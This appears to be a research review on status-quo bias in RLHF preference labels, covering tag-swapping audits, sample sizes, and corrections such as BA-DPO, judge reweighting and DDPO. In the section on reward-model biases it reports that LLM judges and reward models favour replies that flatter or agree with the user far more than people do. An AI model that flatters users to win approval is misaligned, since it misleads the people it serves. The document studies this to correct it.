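These are theorems about idealised learners, with simulations to check them. A rater who compares two replies doesn't find out whether the choice was a success, so the results don't transfer directly to preference labels. They do suggest that an auditor has to vary something the suspected bias depends on. Forced failures expose confirmation bias because that bias depends on how the user interprets failure. The effect of a "current" tag depends on which reply has it, so the auditor should move the tag from one reply to the other.

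### Moving the tag

In Ferrara and colleagues' theorem, the mark is a fixed property of the reply. That is why c can pass from θ to r without changing any prediction. If a coin toss decides which reply gets the tag, the same reply appears both with the tag and without it, and its quality as an answer cannot depend on the coin. The two conditions give

log-odds of choosing A when A has the tag = [r(A) − r(B)] + θ

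log-odds of choosing A when B has the tag = [r(A) − r(B)] − θ

Half the difference between them is θ, and half the sum is A's real advantage.

Suppose that raters choose A 64% of the time when A has the tag and 52% of the time when B has it. The log-odds are 0.575 and 0.080, so θ is about 0.25 and A's real advantage is about 0.33. With no bias, A would win 58% of the time. If A is the current version and the developer has only ever tagged A, the labels will show A winning 64% of the time, which overstates its lead.

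The test measures the tag's full effect on a rater's choice, so θ includes any trust that raters place in the developer's decision to release the current version.

When one reply is tagged "current", raters will assume that the other is new, so θ measures the attraction of "current" relative to "new". A third group of raters who see no tags would serve as a check. In the example, they should choose A about 58% of the time. If they choose it 64% of the time, tagging A has no effect, and the whole effect comes from tagging B. A fourth group could see a meaningless tag such as "sample 7" on one reply, to test whether raters favour any tagged reply.

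The auditor should also randomise which reply appears on the left, independently of which one carries the tag, and show each rater a given pair only once. Raters who see a pair again with the tag on the other reply will guess the purpose of the test.

Half of the tags in such a test are false, and some developers may not want to show their raters false tags. A developer that is rolling out a new version gradually can truthfully tag either version "current", because each is current for some users.

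### How many judgments does the test need?

The usual formula for comparing two percentages, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, is

judgments per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ at 0.64 and p₂ at 0.52, this gives roughly 260 judgments per group, or 520 in total. Detecting smaller biases takes far more judgments. For evenly matched replies, the number is about 15.7 ÷ θ², so halving θ quadruples it.

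| θ | Reply's share with and without the tag | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% and 38% | about 60 |
| 0.25 | 56% and 44% | about 250 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% and 47.5% | about 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 51.2% and 48.8% | about 6,300 |

A test just large enough to detect a bias measures it imprecisely. With 260 judgments per group in the 64% and 52% example, the 95% interval for θ runs from about 0.07 to 0.42. Narrowing it to within 0.05 either side of the estimate would take about 3,200 judgments per group. A developer who runs the smaller test and finds no significant bias should report the interval, because the test could easily have missed a θ of 0.1.

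All of these figures assume independent judgments. One rater's judgments tend to resemble each other, and so do those of raters who share an employer and a set of instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula from survey sampling, the Kish design effect, to show what this costs. If the judgments come in clusters of n, and ρ is the correlation between judgments in the same cluster, the auditor needs more of them by a factor of

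1 + (n − 1) × ρ

If each rater gives ten judgments in one condition and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and 260 becomes about 500. The factor grows with cluster size. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, again with ρ at 0.1, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. They chose that ρ as an example, since nobody has measured it directly for preference raters.

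An auditor can avoid much of this problem by giving every rater both kinds of trial, with the tag on A's reply for some prompts and on B's for others. A rater who prefers A's replies will then choose A more often in both conditions, so most of that preference cancels out when the auditor subtracts one condition's result from the other's. Raters will still differ in θ.

Pooling pairs of unequal quality causes a different error. Suppose that A's reply is better by 2 in half of the pairs and worse by 2 in the other half, and that θ is 0.5. A then wins 55% of all comparisons when A has the tag and 45% when B has it, and the simple calculation gives a θ of only 0.21. This estimate is too low because the tag has little effect on the choice when one reply is clearly better. The auditor can avoid this error by fitting a model that allows each pair its own gap in quality, which requires several judgments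 of every pair in each condition.

### Familiar wording cannot change places

A developer can put the word "current" above either reply, but can't swap how familiar the replies are without rewriting both, which would make them different replies. Because familiar wording is a fixed property of the text, the theorem applies in full, and a shared preference for familiar wording is indistinguishable from a preference for quality.

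Some attributes of a text, such as the name signed to it, are easier to swap than others. Ferrara and colleagues built a test collection in which simulated raters judged replies signed with different names. In 1,462 of its pairs, the two replies had identical text and different signatures. When real raters prefer one signature in such a pair, we can call the preference bias, because a name has no bearing on how well the text answers the question. A preference for familiar wording isn't necessarily bias, because a familiar phrase may also be the clearest one.

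An auditor can randomise the raters' prior exposure. Half of the raters could spend a few days working with replies from assistant A and the other half with replies from B, after which everyone judges the same pairs with the assistants' names hidden. Suppose that A wins 60% of the time among raters exposed to A and 54% among those exposed to B. By the same calculation as before, the effect of exposure is about 0.12, and detecting it would take more than 1,000 judgments per group. This experiment gives better evidence than comparing long-standing users with newcomers, because users decide for themselves whether to stay with an assistant.

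The exposure test also has limits. A few days of reading may have much less effect than two years of daily use. Raters may also learn something useful from the exposure, such as how to navigate A's long tables, and an auditor would count this as familiarity. Both groups have read ordinary prose all their lives, so a shared taste for it would still be mistaken for quality.

Matched rewrites measure how much wording affects raters' choices. An editor takes two replies, A and B, and rewrites each in the other's style. Some raters judge the original pair and others judge the swapped pair. If raters prefer A's content 60% of the time in its own style and 50% of the time in B's, then A's style adds about 0.2 to the log-odds of being preferred. The editor should also lightly rework the originals, so that clumsy editing doesn't count against only the swapped pair, and someone other than the raters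 should check that no facts or steps have been lost. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce matched stories automatically and failed, which suggests that the rewriting has to be done slowly by hand.

The resulting 0.2 includes any real advantage of A's style as well as its familiarity. To separate them, the auditor can combine the two tests and see whether raters who have just been reading A favour its style more than other raters do. The part of the preference that grows with exposure is probably familiarity, and the rest could be either quality or a lifelong habit.

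For settings that come in degrees, an auditor can give each half of the reversal test to a separate group of raters, so that no rater feels obliged to be consistent. With the email agent, one group compares ten confirmations a day with nine, and the other compares ten with eleven. If most raters in both groups choose ten, the auditor repeats the test with new groups who are told that the agent currently asks nine times. If the favourite changes from ten to nine, the raters were favouring whichever number they were told was current. For the warmth of replies, the auditor can ask one group whether replies should be slightly warmer and another whether they should be slightly cooler. But regular users already know how warm replies are, so the auditor can't change what they think is current, and the evidence will be weaker.

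### The same swap with language models

The swap test is cheap when the judge is a language model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, and running the models cost $793.55 in fees.

To test for status-quo bias, the researchers gave each model decisions that a manager might face, with two options, one of which was the status quo, then repeated each decision with the other option as the status quo. The 1,000 tests were based on 200 scenarios across 25 groups of industries. GPT-4o wrote the details of each scenario. The models answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers reversed the order of the answers in a random half of the tests. They checked 300 tests by hand, ten for each bias, and found three with flaws that might have affected the result.

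The score for each test is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If a model rates an option 3 out of 7 when it is the status quo and 6 when it is the alternative, the score is −0.5. A positive score means a preference for the status quo, and a negative score means a preference for change.

On average, the models strongly preferred change. Most of the 30 biases pointed the same way as they do in people. Only two came out strongly negative: status-quo bias and the disposition effect, in which investors sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen.

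This contrasts with Cheung and colleagues' finding that chat models favour inaction in moral dilemmas more than people do. The two results are compatible if the models avoid acting when somebody could get hurt but favour change in business. The scenarios may also have led the models to choose change, because asking a manager to decide between the present arrangement and an alternative suggests that the present one has a problem.

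The scores don't convert into values of θ, because two shifts of the same size can score differently. Moving from 5 to 7 on the scale scores 0.29, and moving from 1 to 3 scores 0.67. The models also date from 2024, and they were choosing between business decisions, not replies. A developer who uses an LLM judge today therefore can't infer the direction of its judge's bias from these results. But the developer could repeat the design with pairs of replies in an afternoon, and θ could turn out to be negative.

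### Looking for traces in labels that already exist

A developer may want to audit labels that it collected long ago without randomisation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to look for a different hidden influence in such data, the raters' state while they worked. They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse and suicide all day, come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

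Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no results yet. Their paper sets out the hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. They predict that raters' preference for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing material. This is the only prediction directly about raters, and testing it would require records that only the companies hold. The pilot would instead give 200 prompts to three versions of one open model, saved at successive stages of its training, and measure how emotional the replies are. Since GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the stage that the pilot focuses on, a positive result would be weak evidence about tired human raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the pilot only tests their measuring instruments and can't show what caused any difference it finds.

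Their suggestions for existing labels are more useful for auditing status-quo bias. An auditor would look for drift within a rater's session, drift over months, and sudden changes shared by many raters around an event such as new instructions or a new model version. Such patterns would not prove that strain caused them, but such a hypothesis loses support if preferences stay flat after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions.

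A release is an event of this kind for status-quo bias. Suppose raters compared versions A and B in the month before B replaced A and again in the month after, and could see each time which version was current. The release moved the tag from A to B, so B's log-odds should rise by 2θ. If B won 50% of comparisons before and 62% after, θ would be about 0.25. The change wasn't randomized, however, and other things may have changed in the same week. For example, the developer may have rewritten the instructions to suit B or sent the raters different prompts. The auditor could compare the change with results for two other versions whose status didn't change over the same period.

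Effects like these are easy to miss in a mixed dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 20% of labels come from raters whose choices have shifted by 15 percentage points, the overall share moves by only three points. The effect of a tag displayed in only one of five interfaces is diluted in the same way. An auditor should analyse the labels from that interface separately, which requires a record of which labels came from it.

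### What were the raters told to reward?

Raters can favour the current version without any bias of their own if their instructions describe it. A developer who likes how its assistant behaves may write guidelines that define a good reply as brief, warm and free of headings, like the assistant's current replies. Raters who follow the guidelines carefully will then choose the current style, and moving a tag will not reveal this preference because it came from the instructions.

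D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is partly survey research, because it elicits, filters and combines people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because the result determines what a model may say. They focus on how developers select and instruct raters. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of survey-research standards in several respects, including whether the questions measure what they are supposed to and whether anybody has defined the population that the raters represent.

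An audit depends on knowing what the labels are meant to measure and whom the raters are meant to represent. If nobody has said whether a label should reflect the quality of a reply or a wish to keep the present assistant, an auditor has no standard for calling the label biased. If the raters are meant to represent future users, a pool of people who have used the assistant for years is the wrong sample, even if they answer honestly.

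Survey researchers typically test how much a question's wording matters by giving different wordings to random halves of the sample. A developer could likewise give a random half of its raters the usual guidelines and the other half a version without any description of the current style. If the current version's lead shrinks among the second group, the usual guidelines were producing part of it. Whether that part is a bias depends on whether the developer had good reasons for what it wrote.

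D'Alonzo and colleagues closely read OpenAI's public reports and documentation since 2017 and conclude that current disclosure is too thin for outsiders to evaluate deployed systems properly. Their evidence concerns what one company discloses, not what its labels contain. Lambert similarly complains that OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, but outsiders don't know how those aims translate into data collection. They therefore can't check whether a model behaves as the raters' instructions said it should.

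### What a dataset has to record

Most of these tests are impossible on public data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that the datasets open to analysis typically contain the prompt, the replies and the choice, often with a timestamp. Rater identities are included less consistently, and records of what raters had seen beforehand are usually missing. MultiPref is better than most. Ferrara and colleagues could use it because it identifies its raters and has four judgments of every comparison, two from crowd workers and two from experts.

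Ghafouri and colleagues list what a dataset must contain before anyone can check whether its labels reflect real preferences: items repeated across sessions, equivalent items in different words, random order of presentation, and several items per rater on each thing the developer wants to measure. An audit for status-quo bias needs these and more. Developers should save this information during labelling, because they can rarely reconstruct afterwards what was on a rater's screen.

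| What to record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Both replies in full, the version that wrote each, and which version was live that day | Identify the status quo in every comparison |
| Every tag, its position, any option already selected, and whether raters could skip | Separate the effect of the tag from position and from defaults |
| How the developer assigned the tags, including the odds if it did so at random | Estimate θ from the swap |
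| A pseudonymous identity for each rater, with their team or employer | Compare raters with one another and allow for clustering |
| Overlap, with several raters judging each pair | Link the raters, and fit a separate quality gap for each pair |
| The time of each judgment and the raters' sessions | Look for drift, and for jumps around a release |
| Which assistants each rater uses, for how long, and what they have labelled before | Test whether preferences follow exposure |
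| The exact question and the version of the guidelines | Check whether the instructions favour the current style |
| The original graded answer, including ties | Find the close calls, where a small bias changes most labels |
| Some pairs repeated to the same rater weeks later, with the first answer hidden | Test whether the tag matters most to raters who contradict themselves |
| Labels the developer discarded, and why | Check whether filtering favoured one version |

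## How can biased labels be prevented or corrected?

A developer who finds that a "current" tag adds 0.25 to a reply's log-odds of being chosen can stop showing the tag. Correcting existing labels is harder, because someone has to decide how much of the raters' preference was a mistake.

### Changing how raters compare replies

Hiding which version is current removes the tag's effect without requiring an estimate of θ. It doesn't correct for any preference for familiar wording, and regular users may still recognise the current assistant's style. It also suits only labels about the quality of a reply, because raters who decide which version to keep need to know which one is current.

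If the tag has to stay on the screen, the developer can assign it by coin toss. In the earlier example, where the new reply is better by 0.3 and θ is 0.5, the new reply wins 69% of comparisons when it has the tag and 45% when it doesn't. The average is 57%, the same as with impartial raters. Randomizing which reply appears on the left similarly offsets a habit of choosing that side.

Raters who have no preference are less likely to fall back on the usual reply if they can mark a tie. The developer then has to decide how to count ties. Ferrara and colleagues dropped them from MultiPref, where they made up 26% of judgments. Suppose 44 out of 100 raters choose the current reply, 30 choose the new one and 26 choose neither. The current reply's share is 59% if the developer drops the ties and 57% if each tie counts as half a vote for each reply. Dropping ties exaggerates the gap if most of them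 come from evenly matched pairs. A tie option can also bring back status-quo bias if the developer keeps the current version whenever raters are undecided, because choosing "no preference" becomes an easy way to vote for that version.

Choosing either reply should take raters the same effort. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) let raters choose "Tie" and asked them to justify every choice briefly.

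Developers can also try to change the question raters think they are answering. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with people who compared short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, while another makes three moves straight towards the goal without reaching it. The first scores −2 and the second −3, so a rater who adds up the points prefers the first, while one who looks for good decisions prefers the second. If raters use one rule and the training method assumes the other, the method may learn the wrong reward.

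In the first study, the researchers showed participants the relevant score for each route, and participants followed the intended rule closely. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate those scores would already know the reward function. In the second study, the researchers taught participants a rule beforehand, which also worked well. But in a follow-up where participants had to apply their training to a new task, they did not follow one of the rules at all, possibly because they were tired. In the third study, the researchers changed only the question on the screen. Answers moved towards the intended rule, but the effect was statistically significant only for some rules in some settings.

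These were driving decisions, so the results may not carry over to chatbot replies. The results suggest that asking "Which reply better answers the prompt?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" is an easy change that might help a little. Training raters to ignore a tag might help more, but the developer should check that the training still works on new kinds of prompt. The same techniques could also create a bias, since the researchers were able to steer people towards either rule.

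Raters may also vote strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgments when they believed their answers would shape a learning system. A rater who wants assistants to remain cautious might choose a refusal even if they think it is the worse reply, and hiding the tag would not prevent this.

### Putting the bias into the training loss

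For labels that already exist, Ferrara and colleagues' BA-DPO estimates the bias while it trains the language model. It changes DPO's loss for each label from −log σ(u) to

−log σ(u + b), with b = θ × [m(chosen) − m(rejected)]

Here u is the chosen reply's reward minus the rejected reply's, using the reward that DPO derives from the language model, and m is 1 for a marked reply and 0 otherwise. The term b is the part of the rater's preference that BA-DPO attributes to the mark. The developer trains θ and the language model together, then discards θ.

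Each label pushes the model towards the chosen reply with a weight of σ(−u − b). At the start of training u is zero, so the weight is σ(−b).

| The rater chose | Weight of the label |
|---|---|
| A marked reply over an unmarked one | 0.38 |
| Either reply, when both or neither had the mark | 0.50 |
| An unmarked reply over a marked one | 0.62 |

When the replies are equally good, raters with this θ choose the marked one 62% of the time. The 62 labels for the marked reply, each with a weight of 0.38, cancel out the 38 labels for the other reply, each with a weight of 0.62, so the model doesn't change. If the marked reply is better, raters choose it more than 62% of the time, and the extra labels still move the model towards it.

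Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method on their collection of signed replies. On average, the collection's 60 simulated raters favoured names associated with women and names associated with Black people by about 1 in log-odds. The table shows how likely each model was to sign with such a name.

| Model and type of name | Before training | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, woman-coded | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
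| 0.5 billion parameters, black-coded | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 8 billion parameters, woman-coded | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 8 billion parameters, black-coded | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO had caused, with no loss in quality according to a separate reward model. It worked least well on black-coded names in the smaller model. Twenty of the simulated raters were biased against those names, so the votes partly cancelled out and θ ended up well below the average bias. BA-DPO might similarly correct too little for status-quo bias if some raters favour whatever is new.

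This was an easy test, because the simulated raters followed the exact formula that BA-DPO assumes. The real raters in MultiPref favoured longer replies. DPO increased the smaller model's average reply from 289 tokens to 385, and BA-DPO reduced that to between 335 and 341, removing about half of the increase. It isn't clear how much of the increase BA-DPO should have removed, since longer replies are sometimes better.

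Ferrara and colleagues therefore also checked how well each model's preferences predicted labels not used in training. A model that has learned a length bias predicts raters' choices better when the replies differ in length than when they don't. For the smaller model, this gap was about 13 percentage points after DPO and at most two after BA-DPO. An older correction with a fixed length penalty removed 77% of the increase in reply length, but that model predicted choices four points worse when the lengths differed than when they didn't, so it had started to favour short replies.

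### Could a developer declare "status quo" as the attribute?

BA-DPO corrects only for an attribute that the developer declares. If the attribute is a tag, the developer could take m from a record of what each rater saw on screen. The labels must also include pairs in which both replies have the mark or neither does, since these show how raters judge quality when the mark cannot favour either reply. When Ferrara and colleagues tried marking the longer reply in every pair, 99.5% of comparisons had exactly one marked reply, so they instead marked a reply only if it was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A developer who has only compared the current version with a candidate has the same problem, and would need to add comparisons between two replies from the same version.

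If the tag has always been on the current version, m also stands for everything else about that version, including any real superiority. BA-DPO would then treat a deserved lead as bias. A safer method is to measure θ by moving the tag, then hold θ fixed during training. In the earlier example, where such a test put θ at 0.25, this correction would cut the current version's share from 64% to 58%. Based on the 95% interval for θ, the corrected share could be from 54% to 62%. The calculation also assumes that the old raters were about as biased as those in the new test.

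Developers need to declare other biases too. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the woman-coded names, BA-DPO removed 28% of the shift towards those names and 1% of the shift towards black-coded names. Similarly, a developer who declared the status quo but not length could be left with a length bias that still favours the current assistant, if it writes the longer replies.

Even with the right θ, the developer has to decide how often the trained model should produce the marked kind of reply. By default, BA-DPO keeps the reference model's rate, which can preserve the status quo. If the reference model writes in the current style 90% of the time, the trained model will do about the same unless the new style is better for reasons that BA-DPO does not attribute to the mark.

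The developer can instead choose a target rate. Moving from a rate p to a target t means adding this amount to the reward of every marked reply:

c = β × [log-odds of t − log-odds of p]

With β at 0.1, going from 90% to 50% takes a change of 0.1 × (0 − 2.20) = −0.22. Ferrara and colleagues tried this on the smaller model after DPO had biased it, training it further on pairs of its own replies that differed only in the signature, without any new labels from raters. The calculated change lowered the share of woman-coded names from 0.96 to 0.74, short of the target of 0.50. They then increased the change to make up for the shortfall, and three runs averaged 0.50.

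These figures are the probabilities the model gave to the names, and the signatures it produced could differ. In one run the probabilities were nearly balanced, but 69% of the signatures still had names associated with Black women. A developer who sets a target should therefore check whether the replies users see meet it.

An even split is a defensible target for the gender that a name suggests. Ferrara and colleagues say that length and formatting have no such fair value, and the same seems true of an assistant's current style. A single target for refusals would be wrong because the right rate depends on what people ask for. The target cannot be determined from the labels, so somebody has to choose it on other grounds.

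### Using a language model to find biased labels

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, correct labels one at a time. An LLM judge assesses the prompt, the replies and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label then gets a weight between zero and one:

weight = σ(k × [cut-off − D])

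Training minimises −log σ(weight × [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]), so a label with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the reward model. In the main experiment, k was 30 and the cut-off was 0.4, so a label with D = 0.3 got a weight of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 got 0.05.

Horter and colleagues used Malberg and colleagues' tests for 30 biases, leaving out stereotyping. They turned each question into a choice between the least and the most biased answer, with three labels favouring the most biased answer for every one favouring the least biased. They then trained a reward model and used it to train Mistral-7B, which had given the least biased answer 42.4% of the time beforehand.

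| Biased labels for each sound one | Sound answers with fixed weights | With the judge's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixed weights failed whatever their size, because reducing every label's weight equally still leaves three biased labels against one sound one. If the judge instead gives each biased label a weight of 0.05 and the sound one 0.95, the sound label outweighs the three biased ones by 0.95 to 0.15. To set such weights, the judge has to consider what the rater chose. In a smaller dataset, Horter and colleagues tried weights based only on how likely the situation was to cause bias, and the model did no better than with fixed weights.

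However, the biased labels were simulated. The researchers also used 20 annotated examples of each type of bias to check whether the judge's scores were inverted, and reversed them if they were. After this correction, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. For the 21 types where it was right more than 85% of the time, training with its weights raised the share of sound answers by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed weights. For the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

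The larger dataset includes status-quo bias, but the smaller one, which covers eight types of bias, does not. Horter and colleagues chart their results by type but do not discuss status-quo bias separately. The overall 67.6% is a poor guide to any one type because gains ranged from almost nothing to more than 80 points.

The method also seems less suited to this bias than to some others. Horter and colleagues open with the Linda problem, in which most people think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That answer is always wrong, so a judge can recognise the mistake in a single label. Choosing the current reply isn't a mistake in itself, so the bias shows only when moving the "current" tag to another reply changes which one people choose.

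A judge that rated every vote for the current reply as probably biased could reverse a correct result. Suppose 80 of 100 raters choose the current reply because it is much better. If each of their labels gets a weight of 0.05 and each of the other 20 gets 0.95, the new reply wins by 19 to 4. Subtracting a θ of 0.5 from the log-odds would only have lowered the current reply's share from 80% to 71%.

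### Biases that the reward model adds

Unbiased labels would not guarantee an unbiased reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied how much people and preference models reward five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite a reply to exaggerate the feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people, four open reward models and three LLM judges evaluated each pair.

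On these pairs, people were slightly less likely to choose replies with the exaggerated features (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36). The LLM judges chose the more flattering reply roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, which the researchers call miscalibration. This figure may be somewhat too high, because their formula scores the human side as 1 if the majority preferred the exaggerated reply and 0 otherwise. A tie therefore counts as a conflict when the model chose the exaggerated reply, even though no majority preferred the other reply.

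The reward models probably learned some of these preferences from their training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, when only one reply had list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, which corresponds to a θ of only 0.18, yet the models' preferences about jargon differed from people's in more than half of the test pairs. A slight preference in the labels, which might have arisen because the chosen answers were better, seems to have become a strong one in the models. A slight preference for the current assistant's style could be amplified in a similar way, so a developer who has corrected the labels should still test the reward model on pairs that differ only in style.

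To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues created extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither reply had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply. They trained the reward model on these new pairs to prefer the plain chosen reply to the altered rejected one. They also mixed in examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the new data close to normal conversations.

After this training, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred the exaggerated replies fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The researchers say they overcorrected for these last two features,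 because before the training the reward models had chosen replies with lists about as often as people did, and replies that agreed with the user somewhat less often.

This design can overcorrect, because the altered reply is always the rejected one and the reward model can learn that the feature is bad in itself. If a developer rewrote only rejected replies in the current assistant's style, the reward model might learn to favour anything that sounded new. The developer could instead include each pair twice, once with the chosen reply in the current style and the rejected one in the new style, and once with the styles swapped. Style would then not predict which reply was chosen, but the reward model would also stop rewarding a style that really is clearer.

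### Combining a few good labels with many cheap ones

Careful human labels are expensive, and AI judges can label many more pairs but have their own biases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels. Suppose an AI judge prefers the new version in 48% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, the judge prefers the new version 47% of the time, while people prefer it 55% of the time. The judge's figure is eight points too low on those 500 pairs, so adding eight points to its 48% gives a corrected estimate of 56% for the large set.

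Their method, DDPO, applies the same correction to DPO's loss:

corrected loss = loss on the large set with AI labels − [loss on the small set with AI labels − loss on the small set with human labels]

If the replies in the two sets came from different models, DDPO also reweights the small set to resemble the large one.

The researchers tested it by taking existing preference datasets, flipping 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge, and restoring the original labels for a fifth of the pairs. On a summarisation task, a model trained with ordinary DPO on this mixture beat the reference summaries 65.0% of the time. DDPO raised this to 78.8%, close to the 80.4% that DPO reached with all the original labels. In a more realistic test, a small language model acted as the AI judge and a larger one stood in for people. The win rates were 72.3% for DPO on the mixture, 79.1% for DDPO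 and 83.7% for DPO with only the larger model's labels.

Random flips favour neither version, so the first test provides little evidence about bias towards one version. Xia and colleagues also did not compare DDPO with ordinary DPO trained only on the good labels, so these tests don't show that the cheap labels helped. A rough calculation suggests that, when a developer estimates a single win rate near 50%, this correction improves on using the good labels alone only if the two kinds of label disagree on less than about a quarter of pairs.

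DDPO treats the human labels as correct. If the human raters saw a "current" tag and the AI judge did not, the correction would add the raters' status-quo bias to the judge's labels. The human labels therefore need to come from raters who cannot see which version is current.

The cheap labels can also come from people. A developer with 10,000 old labels from raters who saw the tag could have new raters judge 500 of the same pairs without it, and use the difference to correct the rest. But in the small retest study described earlier, people changed their answers in 32% of comparisons after only three days. If old and new labels disagreed that often, the developer would do better to use the 500 new labels alone or give the old ones less weight.

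### Who decides that a preference is an error?

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it could be paternalistic for a language model to decide what is true despite people's explicit feedback. They say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They also argue that an AI system should not pick up mental shortcuts that exist to save people effort.

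This defence works for the Linda problem, where logic determines the correct answer. It is weaker for status-quo bias, because the experiments show that tagging an option as the status quo shifts a group's choices, but not which raters were wrong. If the tag changed 12 choices in every 100, nobody can tell which 12. Some of the other raters who chose the existing option may have had good reasons.

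Whether correcting a label is paternalistic also depends on whose preference it records. A company that pays people to judge replies to strangers' questions wants to measure quality, and correcting those judgments doesn't override anyone's wishes about their own life. A user who asks to keep the assistant they rely on is expressing such a wish, and treating it as bias would be paternalistic even if a blind test showed that the user could not tell the assistant from its replacement.

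Leaving the labels uncorrected isn't neutral either. If the tag influenced them, the current version keeps an advantage that comes from the developer's screen design, and training can magnify that advantage.

The developer is a poor judge of what counts as an error because it often has something to gain. A company that wants to retire an expensive model could dismiss users' objections as status-quo bias. Ferrara and colleagues say that separating bias from quality is a normative choice that should involve the people it affects. They also recommend treating estimates of each rater's bias as personal data. A rater with a high bias estimate could otherwise lose work for a sincere but unpopular opinion.

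Hiding the tag is easier to defend than changing raters' answers afterwards, because it only changes what they see before they answer. If the labels have already been collected, the developer can ask the same raters to judge a sample of the pairs again some weeks later without the tag, and correct the labels against those judgments rather than a language model's. The developer should also choose the correction method before seeing which version it helps, apply it equally when raters favour the new version for being new, and publish the results with and without the correction.
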